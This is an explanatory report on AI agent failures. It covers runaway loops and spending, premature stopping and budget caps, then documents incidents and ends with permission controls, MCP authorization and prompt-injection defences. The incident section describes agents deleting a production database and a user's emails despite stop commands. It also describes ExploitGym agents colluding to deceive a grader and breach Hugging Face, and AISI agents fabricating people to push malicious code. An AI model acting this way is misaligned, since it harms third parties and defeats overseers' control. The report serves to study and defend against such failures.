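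When subagents can start subagents, the number of agents may multiply at every level, even if each agent makes only a few calls. Anthropic's early research system sometimes started 50 subagents. If each of those had started 50 of its own, there would have been 2,500 more.

Finally, some goals have no test of completion. An agent told to make the accounts "as accurate as possible" can always find another old entry to check. Agents can also turn a finite request into an endless job. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, agents responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

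### How the cost grows

If each agent starts five subagents, three levels of delegation produce $1+5+25+125 = 156$ agents. A fourth level brings the total to 781.

A single agent's costs can also grow faster than its number of steps, because it rereads its history each time. If the history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 400 a step, the agent reads

$$1{,}000n + 200n(n-1)$$

tokens in $n$ steps. That is about 2.1 million tokens in 100 steps and 201 million in 1,000, so ten times as many steps require almost 97 times as much reading. If all 156 agents ran for 100 steps, they would read about 324 million tokens between them, although none of them had run for unusually long.

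These figures don't include the effects of caching or truncation. Caching makes rereading cheaper, because providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Truncation limits the length of each call, but with a context window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in this example fills the window only after about 500 steps and still reads about 150 million tokens over 1,000 steps. Truncation may also remove the record of earlier failures, making the agent more likely to repeat them.

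### Documented cases

The most expensive well-described case comes from a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to paid online services) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted business transactions, with no attacker involved.

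*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail from the same report. A financial-services company had the agent reconciling anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record. Because the agent also had permission to write to the billing databases, the loop could disrupt transactions as well as waste money.

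The average call cost about $3.30, and the agent made more than four calls a second. A language model rarely replies that fast, so many calls probably ran in parallel or went to other services. At that average price, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill below $700.

Other loops run slowly and use few tokens, so how long a loop lasts is a poor guide to how many tokens it uses. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. The single agent in the calculation above would read that much in about 15 steps.

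*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. In the costliest case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user lost $235 in four days because a fault in Claude Code trapped it in a loop while it was compacting its context. Compaction, which can save tokens, can therefore also cause a runaway loop. Retry loops were the largest group in a larger collection that also includes missing features, although two people sorting the reports agreed only moderately on the cause (kappa = 0.44).

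Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the collection shows that overspending recurs across projects but not how common it is. Counts from companies that sell protection are even weaker evidence. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* identifies 344 cases of harm by agents among more than 7,200 public reports. Its text lists 19 incidents of financial harm, a category that includes runaway bills, but its chart shows 10.

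Security specialists treat runaway spending as part of a wider problem. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its top ten for LLM applications. The category covers accidental overuse as well as attackers who run up a victim's bill. Forcepoint, another security vendor, warns in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams seldom watch cloud bills and finance teams seldom review how agents work. Both teams may therefore miss a loop.

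### How often agents loop

Hou and colleagues built a program that searches code for loops without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. Manual checks confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the sample. Seventeen were unlimited retries, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The other 21 included cyclic workflows and agents that handed work back to an evaluator.

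The 0.7% figure probably underestimates how many projects have the flaw. Other tools found seven loops that the program missed, and the program did not look for agents that stay within a limit but make no progress. The analysis also shows only that the code could run forever, not how often this happens in practice.

Studies of actual runs, including MAST, mostly measure repetition, which does not necessarily become a runaway loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), which tests a language model on opening a mechanical puzzle, defines a loop more precisely as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in one attempt. The model eventually broke out of these loops, but often only after wasting so many steps that it reached the step limit before solving the puzzle. The limit kept it from wasting more steps, but the task still failed.

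Attackers can cause loops much more reliably. *Agents of Chaos* reports that earlier work achieved success rates above 80% with prompt injection, in which a document or tool result contains text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. That figure measures vulnerability to an attack, and no study described here measures what share of everyday runs get out of control.

### Stopping too early

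*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two opposite faults in how agents stop. In a "termination miss", the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. In "premature termination", it stops before its output meets the task's requirements.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but run no experiment. It then said it was ready for the next instruction and ended its turn without calling a tool, which the software treated as the end of the job.

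Many false reports of success seem easy to catch. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied ten models controlling agents in physical environments. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. In the ledger example, software could reject any claim of success if the agent had posted no entry, though this check would not catch a wrong entry.

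A stricter method is to require the agent to supply evidence before it may finish. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this on 22 tasks, each starting with work that was incomplete but could still be completed. Agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs with an ordinary controller, and in none with a controller that required evidence. The 95% interval for the reduction is 41 to 79 percentage points.

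Preventing an early stop does not guarantee that the agent will finish the job. On three kinds of fault that the researchers had kept out of development, the evidence rule eliminated 6 premature stops in 18 runs. But when runs that started from complete work are included, almost the same number ended with supported results, 31 of 36 with the rule and 30 of 36 without it. An agent that must find evidence before it stops also needs a limit, because it may never find any. *SHIELDA* (2025), a proposal for handling agents' errors, recommends explicit completion criteria and referring unclear cases to a supervisor.

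### Why the limit must sit outside the model

A counter in ordinary software can stop an agent after ten attempts without relying on the model's judgement. If developers instead instruct the model to give up after ten attempts, it has to count correctly, keep the instruction in its context and recognise each attempt as a failure. Loops often begin because the model has already failed at one of these.

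In 26 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, the model's output controlled whether the run ended. One project, Bisheng, keeps calling the model as long as its output includes web search requests, so only the model can trigger the exit in the code. A subagent also has no information about what the other subagents have spent unless an outside program keeps the total.

A model's own predictions of failure can still be useful. In *BAGEN* (2026), models recognised impossible tasks late, and their predictions tended to remain optimistic. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead predict failure from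 a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Their method can stop a run after the first few rounds, and the developer chooses how many successful runs to risk losing. At a setting meant to preserve 90% of successful runs, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more compute than the best method that checks each run only once. It requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

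A sensible rule is to let such signals end a run early but never extend it past the external limit. If the agent can start background processes, the limit must cover those too, because ending the agent's loop does not stop them.

### Limits on steps, money and time

A step cap is the simplest limit, and common agent frameworks include one. The cap must cover the whole loop. If each subagent may take ten steps but an evaluator restarts it after every rejection, the run can go on forever without the subagent exceeding its cap. A step cap also doesn't limit how many tokens each step uses. In one of Khan's cases, a component that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

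A money or token budget deals with this directly if all the agents share it. If each of 156 agents has its own $10 budget, the run can cost $1,560. The budget should also cover retries, checkers and any agents started later.

It matters whether a system checks its budget before or after each call. Khan ran a retry task with a two-cent budget under five existing setups. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked money but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the budget in every one of 30 runs. Khan's own program reserved the estimated maximum cost before each call and never exceeded the budget. The repeated runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one clear demonstration than to 30 separate tests.

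Such a small budget also makes a late check look worse than it usually is. One extra call matters little in a $50 budget, but 156 agents working at once could each make one. Parallel agents can also pass the same check together. In another of Khan's tests, three subagents shared a budget of 60 units. Each saw enough left and then spent 23, for a total of 69. The overspending stopped when the program let only one subagent at a time reserve part of the budget.

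Reserving money can hold back useful work, though. Each subagent had to reserve 31 units, so only one of the three could run, although the budget would have covered two. When the program split the 60 units equally, none could start. The estimate may instead be too low for models that reason before answering, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover.

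Some settings labelled "budget" do not stop spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports a case in which an attacker used a forgotten access key to make more than 60,000 requests. Although this case did not involve an agent loop, relying on such a setting to stop one would be risky. A developer should test whether the next call fails once the budget is spent.

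A real limit also cuts off runs that were going well. *TokenCast* (2026) replayed 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4 under seven different budgets. The tightest allowed 30% of the runs to finish, and the loosest allowed 90%. The tightest budget used 45% fewer tokens overall than the loosest, but about 64% more for each run that finished, because so many of the tokens went to runs that it then cut off. These figures do not show how many correct solutions each budget lost, because a run can finish without solving the task.

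Deadlines stop runs that wait for something that never happens, such as a reply from an agent that has crashed, but they protect poorly against overspending. The accounting agent ran up its bill in less than an hour, and at that rate even a five-minute deadline would have allowed more than $4,000 in charges.

### Detecting loops and limiting their damage

Software can also check for repetition directly. For example, it might stop an agent that makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times and gets the same result each time. This catches an agent retrying a revoked password long before a budget runs out. It misses loops in which two agents phrase each message differently, or one agent changes an irrelevant word in every search.

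A detector that looks only at the names of actions would raise false alarms. An agent that reconciles twenty receipts may search, fetch and post twenty times, which would count as a loop under the definition in *Probing an Embodied LLM*. The detector must therefore also check the actions' arguments and whether anything changed, such as the number of unmatched receipts. An agent may also have good reason to check a slow bank transfer repeatedly, so these checks need their own limit and a pause between them.

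A circuit breaker blocks a tool rather than an agent. After, say, five failures in a minute, it blocks all calls to that tool for ten minutes and then allows one trial call. Because it counts failures from all agents together, it can stop a hundred subagents from each retrying the same broken service. It doesn't stop calls that return no error but achieve nothing. In the accounting case, it could have blocked the broken formatting tool, but the agent might then have tried to correct the record with other paid services.

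Some loops do more harm by repeating an action than by spending money. Suppose an agent posts an entry to a ledger, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and posts the entry again. Developers can prevent this by giving each intended entry a unique number and having the ledger ignore any number it has already processed. Software outside the model should assign the number and keep it the same for every retry, because the ledger will accept duplicates if the agent creates a new number each time. Retries still cost money even when the ledger ignores them, so this safeguard doesn't replace a budget.

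When a run reaches a limit, the agent should normally stop and refer the problem to a person. Churchill argues that an agent should do this whenever it meets an error it cannot resolve. The person needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what it has already changed and which error it kept getting. Otherwise, they may just press "continue" and restart the same loop with a fresh budget. The agent also has to wait for the answer without trying other fixes.

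An alert without an automatic stop only works if someone reacts in time. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an earlier edition of the report that describes the accounting case, advises companies to set alerts for sudden changes in token use. Such an alert may reveal a loop that nobody anticipated, but in the accounting case, a response an hour later would have been too late.

### How many attempts are worth paying for

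The right limit on attempts depends on what success is worth and how likely another attempt is to succeed. Suppose a successful attempt is worth $50 and each attempt costs $2. The developer considers every chance of success from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), and the chance is the same for every attempt.

Each failure is evidence that the chance is low. After $n$ failures in a row, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is $1/(n+2)$, so another attempt is worth its cost as long as

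$$\frac{50}{n+2} > 2$$

This holds for up to 22 failures. After 23, the expected gain is exactly $2, so the next attempt would only break even and the agent should stop.

With a cap of $N$ attempts, the chance of success is $N/(N+1)$, and the expected number of attempts is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. The table shows the average gain from different caps. The last column is for the case where half of all tasks are impossible and the uniform prior applies only to the other half.

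| Cap on attempts | Chance of success | Average cost | Average net gain | Average net gain if half the tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2.00 | $23.00 | $10.50 |
| 3 | 75% | $3.67 | $33.83 | $13.92 |
| 5 | 83% | $4.57 | $37.10 | $13.55 |
| 10 | 91% | $5.86 | $39.60 | $9.80 |
| 23 | 96% | $7.47 | $40.45 | −$2.78 |
| 100 | 99% | $10.37 | $39.13 | −$80.43 |

If every task is possible to some degree, lowering the cap from 23 to 5 costs an average of $3.35 per task and leaves one task in six unfinished instead of one in 24. Lowering it to 10 costs only 85 cents per task. But if half the tasks are impossible, the best cap is 3, and a cap of 23 loses money. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies might reasonably choose 5, which does fairly well in both.

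The calculation assumes that every attempt costs the same and is equally likely to succeed. If an agent keeps its failed attempts in its history, each new attempt costs more and the agent may repeat the same mistake, so its cap should probably be lower. The developer can also improve on a single cap by setting different limits for different errors. For example, it may be worth trying several times after a timeout, but not trying again after a password is revoked until someone restores access.

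## Incidents in which agents went beyond their authority

An agent that cannot finish its task may look for a workaround instead of retrying the failed step, and some workarounds exceed its authority. Capping the number of attempts does little to prevent the resulting damage, because a single attempt may be enough to cause it.

Four incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to examine. Only one has an exact count of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, so the other three are little help in estimating how often agents overstep.

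### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent found a long-lived access key on disk, according to Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used the key to delete the live database and its backups. PocketOS founder Crane wrote that this took a single request and nine seconds.

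The key was valid, so Railway's software carried out the agent's request as it would one from any deployment script. Someone deleting the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but requests from software took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware reported, extended the delay to those requests.

These facts are fairly solid because the customer and the hosting company agree on them, although each has an interest in blaming the other. The agent's reasons are less certain. Crane reports that the agent wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken, but a model asked to explain itself will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what caused the action.

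In the second case, an agent apparently lost a clear instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own computer, and could delete mail. Goldman (2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software compacted the agent's context, and in her words, quoted by Willison, "it lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting emails and continued after three commands to stop, sent within about two minutes, until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it by hand.

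Compaction can remove a detail such as a bank fee from an agent's history, and in this incident it seems to have removed the one sentence that limited what the agent could do. The problem did not appear during weeks of successful use on the test inbox, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

The evidence is weaker than in the database case because it comes only from Yue's posts and screenshots. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue was also unsure of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new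 commands to stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and without internet access, although they could fetch software packages from an internal store. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability.

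Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

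On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave messages in the package store, and asked other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI did not use a grader to check how flags were obtained. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive it.

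Their search for information about the grader led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Others found weaknesses in the company's systems and shared those too. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

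The transcripts are evidence against an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered this cheating. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

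OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day.

Agents had been leaving each other messages in the package store since May. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July, after agents had taken control of the store, and restarted them on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

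The counts of agents and messages are well supported. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and traced 100 random messages to their senders. They estimated that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but because many transcripts have gaps, they had records of slightly more than 90% of it. Their findings about the agents' motives are less certain. They spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely for most of the reading on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

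OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed with the investigators on its seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What the number of agents added

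Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Part of the reason is simply the number of attempts. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding usable credentials. A lone agent will almost certainly fail, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

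This holds even if the agents never communicate, but then only two agents on average would find the credentials. With a message board, every agent that reads it can use them. Something similar happened on 11 July. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

The group could also learn from runs that had ended. An agent shuts down once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the grader treats that answer. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they stopped. Others deliberately risked ruining their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured reluctant agents to take part.

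Work could also outlast the agent that started it, so limiting each agent's budget did not limit the project. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

Agents also took their peers' participation as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally, peers discouraged an agent from going further. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

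The agents also interfered with each other's work. Some overwrote shared files that others had asked them to leave alone, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. Nobody ran the same agents in real isolation for comparison, so the size of the group's advantage is unknown. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of the break-in to an instance of its research model, which suggests that one agent could have done much of the damage. But both reports also describe agents building on each other's discoveries.

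### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

"Tens of thousands" is too vague to calculate how often agents joined the attack. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives exact totals for a similar but smaller incident at AISI. The institute set agents a security challenge in a simulated computer network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

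| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

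The 8% figure comes from a hard task with the filters off, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents exceeded their authority in other runs where they had everything they needed.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence about the model's general tendencies than nine independent runs would be. AISI investigated its own test, though it plans an outside review by METR.

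### Which causes need several agents

The incidents had several causes, and most of them can affect an agent working alone.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Needs several agents? |
|---|---|---|
| More access than the task required | database, inbox, AISI | no |
| Instruction lost from context | inbox | no |
| Mistaking real people or systems for part of a test | possibly AISI | no |
| Reward for the wrong result | Hugging Face | no |
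| Credentials within reach of agents that shouldn't have them | database, Hugging Face | no, but sharing spreads the harm |
| An unplanned channel between agents | Hugging Face, AISI | yes |
| Pressure or encouragement from other agents | Hugging Face | yes |

Excessive access is the clearest cause. The agent working on the staging environment did not need to be able to delete a live database, and an agent that was only supposed to suggest deletions did not need permission to carry them out. The Hugging Face attack is different because OpenAI had not granted the access its agents used. They obtained it by exploiting flaws in the package store and using other people's credentials.

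It is harder to establish that an agent mistook reality for a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. AISI calls the evidence mixed and cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In the Hugging Face case, agents stated that the company was out of scope, which fits badly with the explanation that they mistook reality for a test.

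The evidence on rewards comes from OpenAI's review of its training runs. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. Agents could do this without involvement from other agents. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task offline tried to get around the block on internet access.

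Credentials can cause harm whether one agent or many can use them. A single agent deleted the PocketOS database with one misplaced key. At OpenAI, many agents shared a login for the package store, which let them write messages there that others could read. The first message board arose this way in May. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs before the attack, but the agents found another way to leave messages. By then, the research model had probably learned to look for one. OpenAI believes that training its models to work together through an official tool taught them to improvise when the tool was missing.

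OpenAI and AISI were each running many single agents in parallel and had not intended to test a multi-agent system. The agents became connected through a shared location where all of them could write. The same could happen to anyone who runs many agents with access to the same database, code repository or file store, and they may not discover it from the trace of any single run.

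## Limiting what agents may do with tools, and tests of the limits

In all four incidents, agents had or obtained more access than their tasks required. Limits on access, like caps on steps or spending, are more reliable when software outside the model enforces them, because it can block a tool call regardless of the model's reasoning.

### One payment, five checks

Suppose a supplier emails the firm an invoice for €1,200. Maria, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to deal with it, and the agent proposes a tool call that would pay €1,200 into the supplier's account.

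In a sound permission system, software outside the model first confirms which agent is making the call and that it is working for Maria. It then checks the tool and its arguments against a written policy, which might allow payments of up to €2,000 to accounts on the firm's supplier list. If the call passes, an authorization service issues a credential that works only for this payment and expires after five minutes. The payment code runs in a restricted environment that can connect only to the bank. The system marks the bank's reply as untrusted data before returning it to the agent, since outsiders may have written part of it.

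| Step | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Identity check | Any program that can reach the payment tool can use it, and nobody can tell for whom |
| Policy outside the model | A model that misreads the invoice can pay any amount to any account |
| Short-lived credential | A misplaced key still works months later, for unrelated actions |
| Restricted environment | Faulty or malicious code can reach other files and systems |
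| Untrusted label | The agent may treat text in the reply as a new instruction |

The first two steps are separate because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it may take there.

The label on the result gives little protection if only the model sees it, because the model may follow the text anyway. The label is more useful if other software can act on it, for example by refusing to pay into any account whose number came from an email. Even with all five steps, the firm could still pay an approved supplier that has overcharged it.

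### Passing rights to a subagent

Delegation means letting another party act with some or all of one's authority. Under the principle of least privilege, a subagent should receive only the rights that the user has, that its parent agent has and that its task requires. If $U$, $P$ and $T$ are these three sets of rights, the subagent receives their overlap:

$$R = U \cap P \cap T$$

Suppose the possible rights are to read invoices, draft payments and make payments. Maria has all three, but she has given her agent only the rights to read and draft. Tom, an intern, may only read, but he uses an agent that serves the whole department and has all three rights.

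| User | User's rights | Parent agent's rights | Subagent's task needs | Subagent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | read, draft, pay | read, draft | read | read |
| Maria | read, draft, pay | read, draft | read, draft, pay | read, draft |
| Tom | read | read, draft, pay | read, draft, pay | read |

In the second row, the subagent can only return a draft, and Maria has to make the payment herself. In the third, only the limits on Tom's own rights keep him from making payments through the department's agent.

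The same method works for amounts. If Maria may pay up to €5,000, her agent up to €2,000 and the task calls for €1,200, the subagent's limit is €1,200. But a limit on each payment does not limit the total, so the firm also needs a shared cap, as it does for the agents' running costs.

What the task needs is the hardest of the three to establish. A language model often has to estimate it from the request, and the other two sets limit the damage if the estimate is wrong, as it may be.

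### The confused deputy

If the department's agent paid an invoice because Tom asked it to, it would be a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority led it to. Tom may have meant no harm, but attackers can create the same problem with prompt injection.

Agents that each have few permissions can still be unsafe in combination. For example, one subagent might read emails but be unable to make payments, while another makes payments but never sees an email. If an email contains a false payment instruction, the first agent could include it in a summary, and the second could take the summary as a request from inside the firm and pay. Neither agent would have exceeded its permissions, but the email's sender would in effect have gained the right to make payments.

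An outsider may be able to use the rights of every agent that their text can reach, directly or through other agents. If all the agents can message each other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)$ one-way routes between them, so three agents have 6 routes and ten have 90. Shared files add more routes, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

To prevent this, the payment software should treat a message from another agent as data, not as permission. It should check whether Maria authorised the payment, whichever agent asks for it. To do so, each request must include the user's identity and the limits of the original task in a form that the agents can't alter.

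### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an application, called the client, to servers that offer tools and data. Its fifth version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits for building on MCP are downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

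Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases MCP's authorization rules on OAuth, an established standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. When a client sends a request without permission, the server refuses it, and its response specifies where to get permission and which scopes, or kinds of access, the request needs. After the user signs in and approves, an authorization server issues an access token, a credential unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. The client sends this token with every request, and the MCP server must check that the token was issued for that server.

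An MCP server must also not pass the client's token to another service, which might wrongly trust it. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) clarifies that clients must keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements. He considers them clarifications of how long-standing OAuth practice applies to agents, which may work across many systems long after the user has left, rather than new ideas.

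Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem that can arise when an MCP server connects many clients to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent page the next time, which can let a malicious client get access the user never agreed to. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each client separately.

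The specification leaves several problems to developers. Authorization is optional, and the process covers only connections over HTTP. Christian Schneider objects in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not itself identify the user behind a request to the server. A server that uses authorization can identify the user from the access token, but the objection still holds for servers that don't.

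Each server also defines its own scopes. If a payment server has one scope for all payments, the same token covers €12 and €12,000, so the firm still needs a policy on the arguments, such as the amount. Scopes can also accumulate. When an agent needs more access during a task, the specification advises the client to request the new scopes along with all those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it may need again, but an agent that had to write one file may keep the right to write files for the rest of the job.

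The core specification also has no rule for giving a subagent the overlap of rights. If an orchestrator shares its access token with a subagent, the subagent can do everything the token allows.

### Rules for tools and for their arguments

The simplest policy is a fixed allow-list of tools or commands. It is easy to check, but an agent allowed to use a payment tool can pay anyone. People also tend to write broad lists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

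*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose rules also cover the arguments of a tool call. A rule might allow a payment only if it is at most €2,000 and goes to an account on the supplier list. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try something else.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. It writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside content. That policy may be too narrow. For example, if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, it can only allow the agent to find that email. After the agent has read the email, the model proposes a new policy that adds the tools the tasks require.

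At that point a hostile email could influence the policy, so Progent checks whether the change would give the agent more permissions. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, searches for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the payment limit falls from €2,000 to €1,200, no such call exists, so the change takes effect automatically. If the limit rises from €2,000 to €3,000 instead, the solver can find one, such as a payment of €2,500, so the change needs approval.

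The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, but narrowing them can still do harm. If a policy allows payments to any account and a false email leads the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, the solver will accept the change because it only narrows the policy.

### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. The benchmark measures how many user tasks and how many attacks succeed. GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, powered the agents and wrote the policies.

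| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a careful human reviewer | 0% |

On another test, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

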